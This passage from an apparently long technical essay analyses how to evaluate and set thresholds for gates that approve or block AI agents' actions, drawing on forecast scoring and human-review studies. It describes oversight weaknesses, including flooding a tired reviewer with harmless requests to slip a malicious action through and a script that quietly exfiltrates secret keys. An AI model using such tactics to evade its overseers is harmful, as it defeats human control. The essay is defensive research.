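where the weight *w*(*t*) is never negative. The weights need not add up to 1. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier form of the result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and compares it to the way a Fourier transform builds a signal out of simple waves.

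Levinstein explains the weights in terms of decisions. Suppose Alice has a forecast of rain but doesn't yet know whether she will use it to decide about an umbrella, a picnic or baseball tickets. Each decision has its own threshold. If *w*(*t*) is her probability of facing a decision with threshold *t*, multiplied by the stakes of that decision, then the score is the loss she should expect from relying on the forecast. So choosing a scoring rule amounts to guessing which decisions people will use the forecast to make.

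*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows by integration that the Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, *w* = 2. If the overseer approves the action, the loss is *t* at every threshold below *p*, and the weighted total is ∫₀ᵖ 2*t* d*t* = *p*². If the overseer rejects it, the loss is 1 − *t* at every threshold above *p*, and the weighted total is ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)².

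The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirmed the identity numerically on simulated forecasts. In one case, the weighted average of threshold losses and the direct calculation both gave a gap of 0.0891 bits per round between a combined forecast and the ideal one.

Strict gates have thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The Brier score gives that range about one-ninetieth of the weight it gives to thresholds between 10% and 90%. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is about one-half. Neither score was designed for gates, but the logarithmic score is much more sensitive to how well a forecast performs at low thresholds.

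Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended Schervish's result to forecasts of averages and percentiles, and proposed plotting the average loss at each threshold instead of summing it across thresholds. They named the plot a *Murphy diagram*, after the Murphy of the Brier score decomposition. If one forecast has the lower loss at every threshold, it is better under every proper score and for every decision of this kind. If the curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the threshold.

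The curves for CLEARING and FLAGGING cross at a threshold of about 5.4%. For thresholds *t* from 0.1% to 9.1%, CLEARING misses 9 bad actions and stops 909 acceptable ones, for a total loss of 9 + 900*t*. For thresholds from 0.6% to 80%, FLAGGING misses 60 bad actions and stops 10 acceptable ones, for a total loss of 60 − 50*t*. CLEARING is better between 0.1% and 5.4%, and FLAGGING is better between 5.4% and 80%. Below 0.1% both gates stop everything, and above 80% both allow everything. FLAGGING has the better Brier score because its advantage extends over about 75 percentage points of threshold and CLEARING's over only about five.

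The solar flare forecasts show the same thing in real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the forecasts from Trinity College Dublin had lower losses than the Korean ones for thresholds up to about 30%, and higher losses above 50%. The forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean ones for any use.

Another popular summary, the *area under the ROC curve*, has the same problem. The ROC curve plots the share of bad actions a gate stops against its false-block rate as the tolerance varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad action has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen acceptable one, counting ties as half. It is 0.91 for CLEARING and 0.70 for FLAGGING, even though FLAGGING is better for a gate with a tolerance of 10%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts the statistician David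 Hand's finding that, for a calibrated classifier, this area is also an average over thresholds, with undesirable weights. The weights depend on the forecasts under evaluation, so they can differ between two predictors being compared.

A developer who knows the gate's tolerance can choose a score that puts most of its weight near that threshold. Merkle and Steyvers describe a family of scores with weights proportional to *t*^(α−1)(1 − *t*)^(β−1), where the ratio α/(α + β) sets the threshold to emphasize. A tolerance of 0.5% requires a β that is 199 times α. Increasing both in proportion concentrates the weight more narrowly around the threshold, but the score then barely changes between forecasts far from it. With α = 30 and β = 90, which emphasizes a threshold of 25%, constant forecasts of 50% and 85% get practically the same score. That does no harm when choosing between two finished predictors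 for a known tolerance, but it will mislead anyone who later changes the tolerance.

The threshold loss at the tolerance is also easy to measure. As *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out, the forecast affects this loss only through which side of the threshold it falls on. An auditor can therefore estimate the loss without seeing the predictor's probabilities, using the gate's decisions and the overseer's verdicts on a random sample of allowed and stopped actions.

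### The cost-loss rule

The penalties of *t* and 1 − *t* come from a simple model of decisions that meteorologists have used since the 1920s. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes the model for someone who can either pay a cost *C* for protection against bad weather or risk a loss *L*. A road authority, for example, can grit the roads or risk ice. For a gate, protection means stopping the action, so *C* is the lost work and delay from a stop, and *L* is the loss from letting a bad action through.

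Stopping an action costs *C* for certain. Allowing it costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The gate should therefore stop the action when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The best tolerance is *C*/*L*. If a bad action does 200 times as much damage as a stop, the tolerance should be 0.5%.

The threshold loss is the same model, measured relative to a perfect gate and in units of *L*. A perfect gate would stop only the bad actions and lose *C* on each. Compared with that gate, an unnecessary stop loses an extra *C*, and a miss loses an extra *L* − *C*. Dividing both by *L* gives *t* and 1 − *t*, where *t* = *C*/*L*.

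The model includes the cost *C* even when the stopped action was bad, because the agent is assumed to still need another way to do its task. If stopping a bad action cost nothing, the tolerance would be *C*/(*L* + *C*), or one in 201 instead of one in 200. A more important correction applies when stopping prevents only part of the damage, for instance when the agent has already sent half of a batch of messages. Richardson shows that the threshold is then the cost of stopping divided by the preventable part of the loss, which makes it higher.

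The rule also treats the forecast as the true probability. If 5% of the actions with a 0.4% forecast are bad, a gate with a 0.5% tolerance allows them even though their risk is ten times the tolerance. Calibration lets a developer calculate the tolerance from costs instead of finding it by trial and error.

Minimizing the average cost is not always the right aim. Someone who could not survive a single large loss should stop actions at lower probabilities than *C*/*L*. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a number for how much each outcome matters to the person, and the rest of the argument stays the same. The difficult step is estimating *L*, which varies enormously from one kind of action to another.

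For weather decisions, Richardson lists cost-loss ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. A gate with a tolerance of 0.5% needs reliable information about risks smaller than any of these.

### From quality to value

Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, which proper scores encourage. *Quality* is agreement between forecasts and what happens. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecasts to make decisions. The Brier score and its parts measure quality. The purpose of a gate is to provide value, which depends on *C* and *L* as well as on the predictor.

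Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, measured value on a scale set by a perfect forecast. The *relative economic value* of a forecast is

*V* = (*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*ₚ),

where *E* is the total cost of acting on the forecast and *E*ₚ is the cost with perfect foresight. *E*₀ is the cost of the better of the two policies that need no forecast, which are to protect every time or never. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and one that saves nothing has a value of 0. The value is negative if the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

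A forecast with a poor score can still have high value for some users. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* reports on a system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting points. Its five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of precipitation in a day, which happened 2% of the time, improved on the Brier score of a constant forecast by only 6%, but their value reached about 0.6 for users with low cost-loss ratios. The 6% is an average value for an imaginary population of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, most of whom would never act on a risk of a few percent.

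An average of this kind makes sense for a weather service, whose many users have different cost-loss ratios. ECMWF defends one of its headline scores on these grounds, as a measure of how well its forecasts support decisions. A gate with a fixed tolerance has only one cost-loss ratio, so its developer can calculate *V* directly.

Users with low cost-loss ratios also need finer forecasts. Richardson's 2000 study found that standard measures of skill differed little between 10 and 50 runs of the weather model, while many users gained substantially from the larger number. If the probability is the share of runs in which the event occurs, ten runs can't produce a value between 0% and 10%, and someone who must act at 2% needs to distinguish probabilities within that range.

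### The three predictors as gates

Now suppose that the loss from letting a bad action through is 200 times the loss from a stop, so *L* = 200*C* and the tolerance is 0.5%. Of the 10,000 proposed actions, 100 are bad. Stopping everything gives a total loss of 10,000*C*, and allowing everything gives 100 × 200*C* = 20,000*C*, so without a forecast it is better to stop everything. A perfect gate would stop only the 100 bad actions, for a total loss of 100*C*.

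FLAT forecasts a 1% risk for every action, which is above the tolerance, so its gate stops them all and has a value of 0. FLAGGING's gate also stops everything, because even its lower forecast, about 0.6%, is above the tolerance. CLEARING's gate allows the 9,000 actions with a 0.1% forecast, 9 of which are bad, and stops the other 1,000. The stops contribute 1,000*C* and the misses contribute 9 × 200*C* = 1,800*C*, for a total of 2,800*C*. The gate's value is therefore (10,000 − 2,800)/(10,000 − 100), or about 0.73, even though CLEARING improves on FLAT's Brier score by only 7%.

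The table repeats the calculation for less costly mistakes.

| Predictor | Tolerance 0.5% (*L* = 200*C*) | Tolerance 2% (*L* = 50*C*) | Tolerance 10% (*L* = 10*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | stops all; cost 10,000*C*; value 0 | allows all, 100 bad; cost 5,000*C*; value 0 | allows all, 100 bad; cost 1,000*C*; value 0 |
| CLEARING | allows 9,000, 9 bad; cost 2,800*C*; value 0.73 | allows 9,000, 9 bad; cost 1,450*C*; value 0.72 | allows all, 100 bad; cost 1,000*C*; value 0 |
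| FLAGGING | stops all; cost 10,000*C*; value 0 | allows 9,950, 60 bad; cost 3,050*C*; value 0.40 | allows 9,950, 60 bad; cost 650*C*; value 0.39 |

At a tolerance of 2%, FLAT's gate allows all 100 bad actions. It still stays within the limit that calibration guarantees, because only 1% of the actions it allows are bad. All three gates stay within that limit, though their miss rates are 100%, 9% and 60%. The predictor's resolution near the tolerance determines how many bad actions a gate catches and how much acceptable work it lets through.

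"Near the tolerance" can be made exact. When a gate allows an action with a calibrated forecast *p*, it saves the cost of a stop, *C*, and takes on an expected loss of *pL*. The net saving is *C* − *pL*, which equals *L* times the distance from *p* up to the tolerance. Compared with stopping everything, the gate therefore saves

*L* × the sum of (tolerance − *p*) over all allowed actions.

For CLEARING at 0.5%, this is 200*C* × 9,000 × 0.004 = 7,200*C*, the difference between 10,000*C* and 2,800*C*. A predictor saves something only if many of its forecasts are well below the tolerance. FLAGGING has no forecasts below 0.5%, so it saves nothing, even though its forecasts for 50 dangerous actions are excellent.

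The formula also shows which improvements to a predictor are useless to a gate. Suppose a developer improves CLEARING so that it splits the 1,000 actions at 9.1% into 500 at 15% and 500 at 3.2%. The new predictor is still calibrated, and its resolution is almost 50% higher. But at a tolerance of 0.5%, the gate still stops all 1,000 actions, so its loss does not change.

When a gate stops everything, raising its tolerance lets work through but can increase the total loss. With *L* still at 200*C*, a gate that uses FLAGGING with a tolerance of 1% allows 9,950 actions, 60 of them bad, for a total loss of 12,050*C*. That is more than the loss from stopping everything, so the gate's value is about −0.21 and the overseer would be better off without the agent. FLAGGING is still perfectly calibrated.

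*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar result for people deciding whether to rely on an AI tool. Gans compares the tool to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, with any gap over 6 metres unsafe. The average gap is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres, which is above the safe limit. A walker who cannot see the supports should therefore stay off the bridge, while one who can see them can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Relying on FLAT is like walking without seeing the supports, because FLAT gives a correct average but does not show which actions are more likely to be approved.

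### When a person's answer is worth its cost

Most gates can also ask a person. Let *A* be the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and suppose for now that the answer is always right. The gate pays *A* for every question, and a further *C* whenever the answer is no, so asking costs *A* + *pC* on average. This is cheaper than allowing the action, at *pL*, when *p* is above *A*/(*L* − *C*). It is cheaper than stopping the action, at *C*, when *p* is below 1 − *A*/*C*. The gate should therefore ask when

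*A*/(*L* − *C*) < *p* < 1 − *A*/*C*.

Without a reviewer, the gate would choose whichever of allowing and stopping has the lower expected loss. The reviewer's answer therefore reduces the expected loss by min(*pL*, *C*) − *pC*. This reduction is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of *C*(1 − *C*/*L*) when *p* is *C*/*L*. If the loss from asking exceeds that maximum, the gate should never ask.

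With *L* = 200*C* and *A* = *C*/4, the gate should send the reviewer every action with a forecast between 0.13% and 75%. Adding a reviewer makes the gate stricter by lowering the cut-off for acting without review from 0.5% to 0.13%. CLEARING's gate still allows 9,000 actions and sends the other 1,000 to the reviewer, which reduces its total cost from 2,800*C* to about 2,140*C*. FLAT's gate sends all 10,000, which reduces its total cost from 10,000*C* to 2,600*C*. FLAGGING's gate sends 9,950 and stops 50, and its total cost is about the same as FLAT's.

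Asking thus makes the two weaker predictors usable, but only by having the person decide nearly every case. If asking costs *C*/10, the lower cut-off falls to 0.05%, and even CLEARING's gate should ask about every action. The predictor then no longer saves money, though it might still be needed if nobody can answer 10,000 questions.

These results change sharply if the reviewer approves every acceptable action but also one bad action in five, a share that may grow as the reviewer gets more questions. The expected loss from asking is then *A* + *p*(0.8*C* + 0.2*L*), and with *A* = *C*/4, asking is the best option only for forecasts between 0.16% and 1.8%. For an action with a 9.1% forecast, the expected loss is about 4*C* from asking and *C* from stopping the action. Under these assumptions, the usual design, in which a gate sends its most suspicious cases to a person, is a mistake. The gate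 should stop those cases and ask about the ones just above the lower cut-off.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, because an unfamiliar situation may need no advice if every plausible view of it leads to the same action. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) make this argument in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that can buy advice from a language model. Their controller predicts the possible answers, works out what the agent would do after each, and asks only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the price.

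An agent that asked an advisor selectively was tested on two navigation tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. On one task, its average return was slightly higher, by about 0.03, than that of an agent that never asked. It called the advisor about 80 times. An agent that always asked made about 3,400 calls and did worse than the one that never asked. On the other task, asking selectively had no measurable benefit.

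Shihab and colleagues compared the controller with other strategies given the same number of calls to an advisor. It beat random timing in only one of four comparisons and never beat simply asking early in each episode. Its gain came from asking rarely, and the experiment did not show that it had learned *when* to ask. The advisor was a small language model that suggested actions, so the figures do not carry over to human reviewers. But a gate that consults human reviewers selectively should also have to beat one that consults them equally often at random.

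### Whether calibration matters more than sharpness

An influential argument from machine learning appears instead to rank calibration above sharpness. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions. It notes that two models can have the same proper score but differ in calibration and sharpness, and argues that "it is much better to be calibrated than sharp".

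Their theoretical argument is that if a model is calibrated, the average of any quantity that depends on the outcome is the same under the model as in reality. They conclude that a calibrated model correctly estimates the long-run reward of a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions. In the running example, FLAT correctly predicts that allowing all 10,000 actions will let through 100 bad ones, for a total loss of 100*L*, and no predictor could estimate that loss better.

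The argument is weaker when the agent has to choose between policies. One plan might use only the 9,000 actions that CLEARING rates at 0.1%, and another might use only the 1,000 it rates at 9.1%. FLAT predicts a 1% rejection rate for both plans and is wrong about each by a factor of about ten. It is calibrated for the original mixture of actions, which each plan changes. To compare plans correctly, a model has to be calibrated under each of them. This is a form of calibration within groups, which FLAT lacks. Malik and colleagues concede that a constant forecast of this kind is not useful.

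For a gate, the claim can fail even when the scores are equal. Suppose CLEARING overestimates the risk of its 1,000 riskier actions, giving them 17.6% instead of 9.1%. Its Brier score then worsens to 0.0099, the same as that of FLAT, which is perfectly calibrated. At a tolerance of 0.5%, however, the miscalibrated CLEARING still allows the same 9,000 actions and has a value of 0.73, while FLAT has a value of 0. Miscalibration harms a gate when it moves forecasts across the tolerance. If CLEARING instead gave those 1,000 actions 0.4%, the gate would allow all 100 bad actions.

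The experiments by Malik and colleagues support a narrower claim that does hold for gates: recalibrating a given predictor improves the decisions based on it. They compared the same learning methods with and without recalibration, so they did not give up sharpness for calibration. Recalibration raised the total reward on all four real datasets in which an agent repeatedly chose among options, from 208 to 604 in the largest case. On a simulated running robot, it matched the best existing method with half the data. Recalibration adds little computation, so a developer has little reason to skip it. But the developer should first choose the predictor, based on how well each candidate separates actions around the tolerance, and then recalibrate it.

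## Whose judgment is predicted, and how reliable it is

The examples so far have labelled every action either bad or acceptable, which assumes that the overseer has one settled opinion of it. But reviewers disagree with each other, and the same person may approve a command late in the day that they would have refused in the morning. Before training a predictor, a developer therefore has to choose whose judgment it should predict, and under what conditions that person judges.

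### One objection among five

Suppose an agent asks to install a software package from an unfamiliar source. Five people review the request; four approve it and one objects. The correct forecast depends on which judgment the developer wants to predict.

| Target | Correct probability of rejection | Gate with a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five | 0% | allows |
| One of the five, picked at random | 20% | stops |
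| Most cautious of the five | 100% | stops |
| Quick click of a busy user | perhaps 3% | stops |
| View of the five after a long discussion | near 0% or near 100% | depends on the reason for the objection |

The 3% is the share of permission prompts that users of the coding agent Claude Code reject, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the last row, the fifth reviewer may have noticed that the package's name differs by one letter from a popular package's, a common trick for spreading malicious code. The other four would probably change their minds once they heard this. If the fifth reviewer had instead misread the name, the objection would disappear.

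Careful review defines a bad action, so the last row is the target that matters most here. It also takes the most work to collect, because someone has to review every labelled example carefully. Clicks take almost no extra work, since users produce them as they use the system. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than what people prefer.

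The choice of target matters just as much when the reviewers are a sample. If 20% of a large pool of reviewers would reject the package, a new panel of five would reject it by majority vote 6% of the time and would include at least one objector 67% of the time. One objection among five is also weak evidence that 20% of the pool would reject the package, because the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.5% to 72%.

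Developers often collect several verdicts on each example and keep only the majority. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can distort calibration. In its simulated example, 70% of annotators give one label to a cluster of ambiguous cases and 30% give another. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor, made the model more certain about these cases. Its calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority label, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against a randomly chosen annotator.

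The opposite mistake is to test a good forecast against the wrong labels. If one in five reviewers would reject each of 100 actions, a predictor of individual verdicts should forecast a 20% chance of rejection for each action. The majority would reject none of them, so testing against majority labels would show an error of 20 percentage points. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes this point about any classifier that perfectly reproduces the spread of human judgments.

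Tao and colleagues found that recalibrating with one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as using the full distribution of annotations. If the target is a random reviewer's judgment, a developer can therefore have one randomly chosen reviewer judge each action and spend the remaining budget on more actions.

A vote share is not the probability that the majority is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that the two would match only if winning answers chosen by 60% of people were correct 60% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the majority is more likely to be right than its vote share suggests if people make independent mistakes. For example, if each of five reviewers is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time.

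When reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether a command deletes the only copy of a file, adding more reviewers usually brings the verdict closer to the truth. If they disagree instead about how much risk is acceptable, adding reviewers only measures the split more precisely, and the developer still has to decide whether objections from one reviewer in five are enough to stop an action.

### How disagreement limits every predictor

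Let *π* be the share of reviewers who would reject a given action. If the target is the verdict of a random reviewer, no predictor that sees only the action can do better than to forecast *π*. The verdict then still has a variance of *π*(1 − *π*), which comes from the choice of reviewer. By Murphy's decomposition,

highest possible resolution = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of *π*(1 − *π*).

Suppose 500 of 10,000 actions are contested, with 20% of reviewers rejecting each one, and nobody would reject the other 9,500. The base rate is 1%, so the uncertainty term is 0.0099, as in the earlier examples. The average of *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008. No predictor can therefore have a resolution above 0.0099 − 0.008 = 0.0019, or 19% of the uncertainty, whereas FLAGGING reached 32% when every action had a settled verdict. Even with the best possible predictor, a gate has to treat all 500 contested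 actions alike. It can stop them, although reviewers would have approved 400, or allow them and let through 100 that reviewers would have refused.

Slight disagreement about routine actions is an even bigger problem for a strict gate. If reviewers reject 1% of the most routine actions, such as deleting a temporary file, because they misread or misclick, then no action has a true rejection probability below 1%. A gate with a tolerance of 0.5% would block every action, however accurate its predictor. Using the majority of three independent verdicts would lower the minimum rejection probability to 0.03%.

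People can disagree widely about everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve every action separately. Of these, 12% refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 65% refused to let it read private messages, and 79% refused a public post about the trip. A predictor given the exact rejection rate for each of the seven actions that overreached would explain only about 17% of the variation in the group's 238 verdicts on them. It would explain more across all 18 actions, because the group approved 94% of the actions the task required.

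Knowing who will review an action can raise the limit on how accurately the verdict can be predicted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed a labelling case study and traced much of the disagreement to stable tendencies of particular annotators. Suppose one reviewer in five always rejects the 500 contested actions and the other four never do. A predictor that knows who is on duty could forecast every verdict correctly. But the agent's permissions would depend on the rota, which is hard to defend if that reviewer's objections concern safety rather than taste.

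Small panels also understate disagreement. If *v* is the share of rejections in a panel of *n* reviewers, *v*(1 − *v*) is on average only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true *π*(1 − *π*). A panel of five therefore understates disagreement by a fifth on average, and a single reviewer shows none. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects this for two or more reviewers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same bias in entropy, another measure of disagreement.

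### Simulated reviewers who disagree and tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured disagreement among simulated reviewers about the actions of coding agents. He collected 125 actions, weighted towards hard cases such as installing an unknown package, deploying to a test server or running a disguised deletion command. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model then judged the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer.

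Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from the pragmatic reviewer, who called 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called 45 safe. The cautious reviewer and the compliance officer had a pairwise kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer had a kappa of only 0.42 with one and 0.47 with the other. The three reviewers' majority label matched Turan's own label on 74% of the actions.

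These numbers show how much the choice of reviewer can matter, but they don't estimate how often people disagree. Turan chose three different attitudes to risk, which made some disagreement likely from the start, and the actions were unusually hard. But simulation could understate human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that developers optimize language models to predict the majority label, which does little to train them to reproduce the variation in people's labels.

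Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that level by the 65th review. An automated guard scores the 125 actions and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard allowed or the reviewer approved.

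| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, safety is highest when the guard sends only some actions to the reviewer, because reviewing harmless actions uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a later, dangerous one. The cost of a question, *A* in the previous section, should therefore include the extra mistakes it causes in later answers. An attacker could exploit this effect by surrounding one malicious action with harmless requests. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let such an attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that sent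 26% kept the attack's success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless requests.

Turan says that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The curve also leaves out rest breaks and starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The failure rates are high partly because the guard was weak on these hard cases. To set an escalation rate, a developer would need a fatigue curve measured on the actual reviewers, and Turan proposes such a study as the next step.

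### What people catch in practice

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. Before making this mode the default on most plans, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

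The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers also stopped a smaller share as sessions lengthened, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits Turan's idea of fatigue, but the results don't fit his starting point, since even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

The testers would have added little as a second check, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. In a test like this, a developer cannot multiply the two miss rates, because that assumes the person and the classifier fail independently.

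The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to read carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command, of a kind the researchers considered obvious. Anthropic reports no false-block rates from the experiment, and a gate that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the planted commands. It also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been faster to approve from the start. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted in a blog post that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but stressed that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

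The result is weak evidence about human judgment in general, because people respond differently to different requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of that gap must exist because most of the prompts are harmless. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action separately stopped 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They faced only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the actions. Approval prompts are also only one form of supervision. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

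A small change in procedure can also change people's verdicts. Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. Of those who chose "ask" for private data, 17 of 23 then let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who had set no rules. These groups are not directly comparable, because the most cautious people had already chosen "never". If everyone who chose "never" is counted as refusing and everyone who chose "allow" as approving, 19 of the 35 people who set rules (54%) gave access, which is still a higher share. The exact difference is uncertain because the groups are small.

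These catch rates change the earlier calculation of when a gate should ask a person. Suppose, as before, that a stop costs *C*, a bad action costs 200*C*, and asking costs *C*/4. If the reviewer approves every acceptable action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, asking is better than allowing the action only for forecasts above 0.92%, and better than stopping it only for forecasts below 0.43%. No forecast meets both conditions, so the gate should never ask. If the reviewer stops 59.6% of bad actions, the gate should ask for forecasts between 0.21% and 0.92%. A developer who adds a human reviewer to a gate should therefore measure the reviewer's miss rate as carefully as the predictor's.

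Rest may not fully restore a reviewer's judgment. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that using it for a long time also erodes the knowledge and critical thinking that oversight requires. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from settings other than the supervision of AI agents. If they are right, the careful judgment that a gate should predict may get worse in the years after the gate takes over routine decisions.

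### Harm that the overseer would approve

The harmful actions that a gate allows are of two kinds:

- bad actions that the predictor wrongly clears
- harmful actions that the overseer would approve.

Better prediction reduces only the first kind. Suppose all 100 bad actions in the running example are harmful, and the overseer would also approve 40 harmful actions among the other 9,900. CLEARING's gate, with a tolerance of 0.5%, lets through 9 of the bad actions. It also stops about 9% of the acceptable ones, so if the 40 are typical of these, about 36 of them get through, for a total of about 45 harmful actions. A perfect predictor would stop all 100 bad actions but let through all 40 that the overseer would approve, so the total would fall only from about 45 to 40.

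The second kind is much larger when the target is a quick click. A perfect predictor of what Anthropic's testers clicked would have stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode stopped 937 because Anthropic built its classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, rather than to imitate users' clicks. The experiment is therefore evidence against using clicks as the target, but it does not show that a learned model can predict careful human judgment.

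Reviewers often approve harmful actions because the prompt does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files and found uninformative approval prompts behind 31 of them. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, some of which are also among the 31, users had set the agent to run without asking for approval.

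*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent runs a script that is supposed to check a project's dependencies. The script reads a file of secret keys and tries to send it out, though nothing in the request or the command suggests this. On a benchmark with such cases, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without any approval system. Five systems that read only text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and a system that also received a report of the command's observed effects reduced it to 6.7%. The same report should help a human reviewer, who can't learn these effects from the command alone. In such cases, the developer needs to improve what the overseer sees before trying to predict the overseer's verdict more precisely.

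Sometimes a user requests a harmful action knowing what it will do. A gate that predicts the user's approval offers no protection in these cases, so someone else, such as the user's employer, has to be the overseer, or the developer has to forbid the action outright. Anthropic separated requested from unrequested harm when it had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model did the grading, so the difference may not be due to auto mode alone.

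### Working out what the reviewer believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to learn from reviewers who misunderstand what they see. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that takes this feedback at face value learns that hovering in front of a ball is good. If the system knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, it could learn that they value grasping.

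Their model describes behaviour by a list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Let *λ* be the list of features that the code really has, *ε* the list that the reviewer believes it has, and *R* the value that the reviewer puts on each feature. Then

reviewer's score = *ε* · *R*, and true value = *λ* · *R*,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. If the system knows what the reviewer believed, it can work out *R* from the scores and then apply it to the real features.

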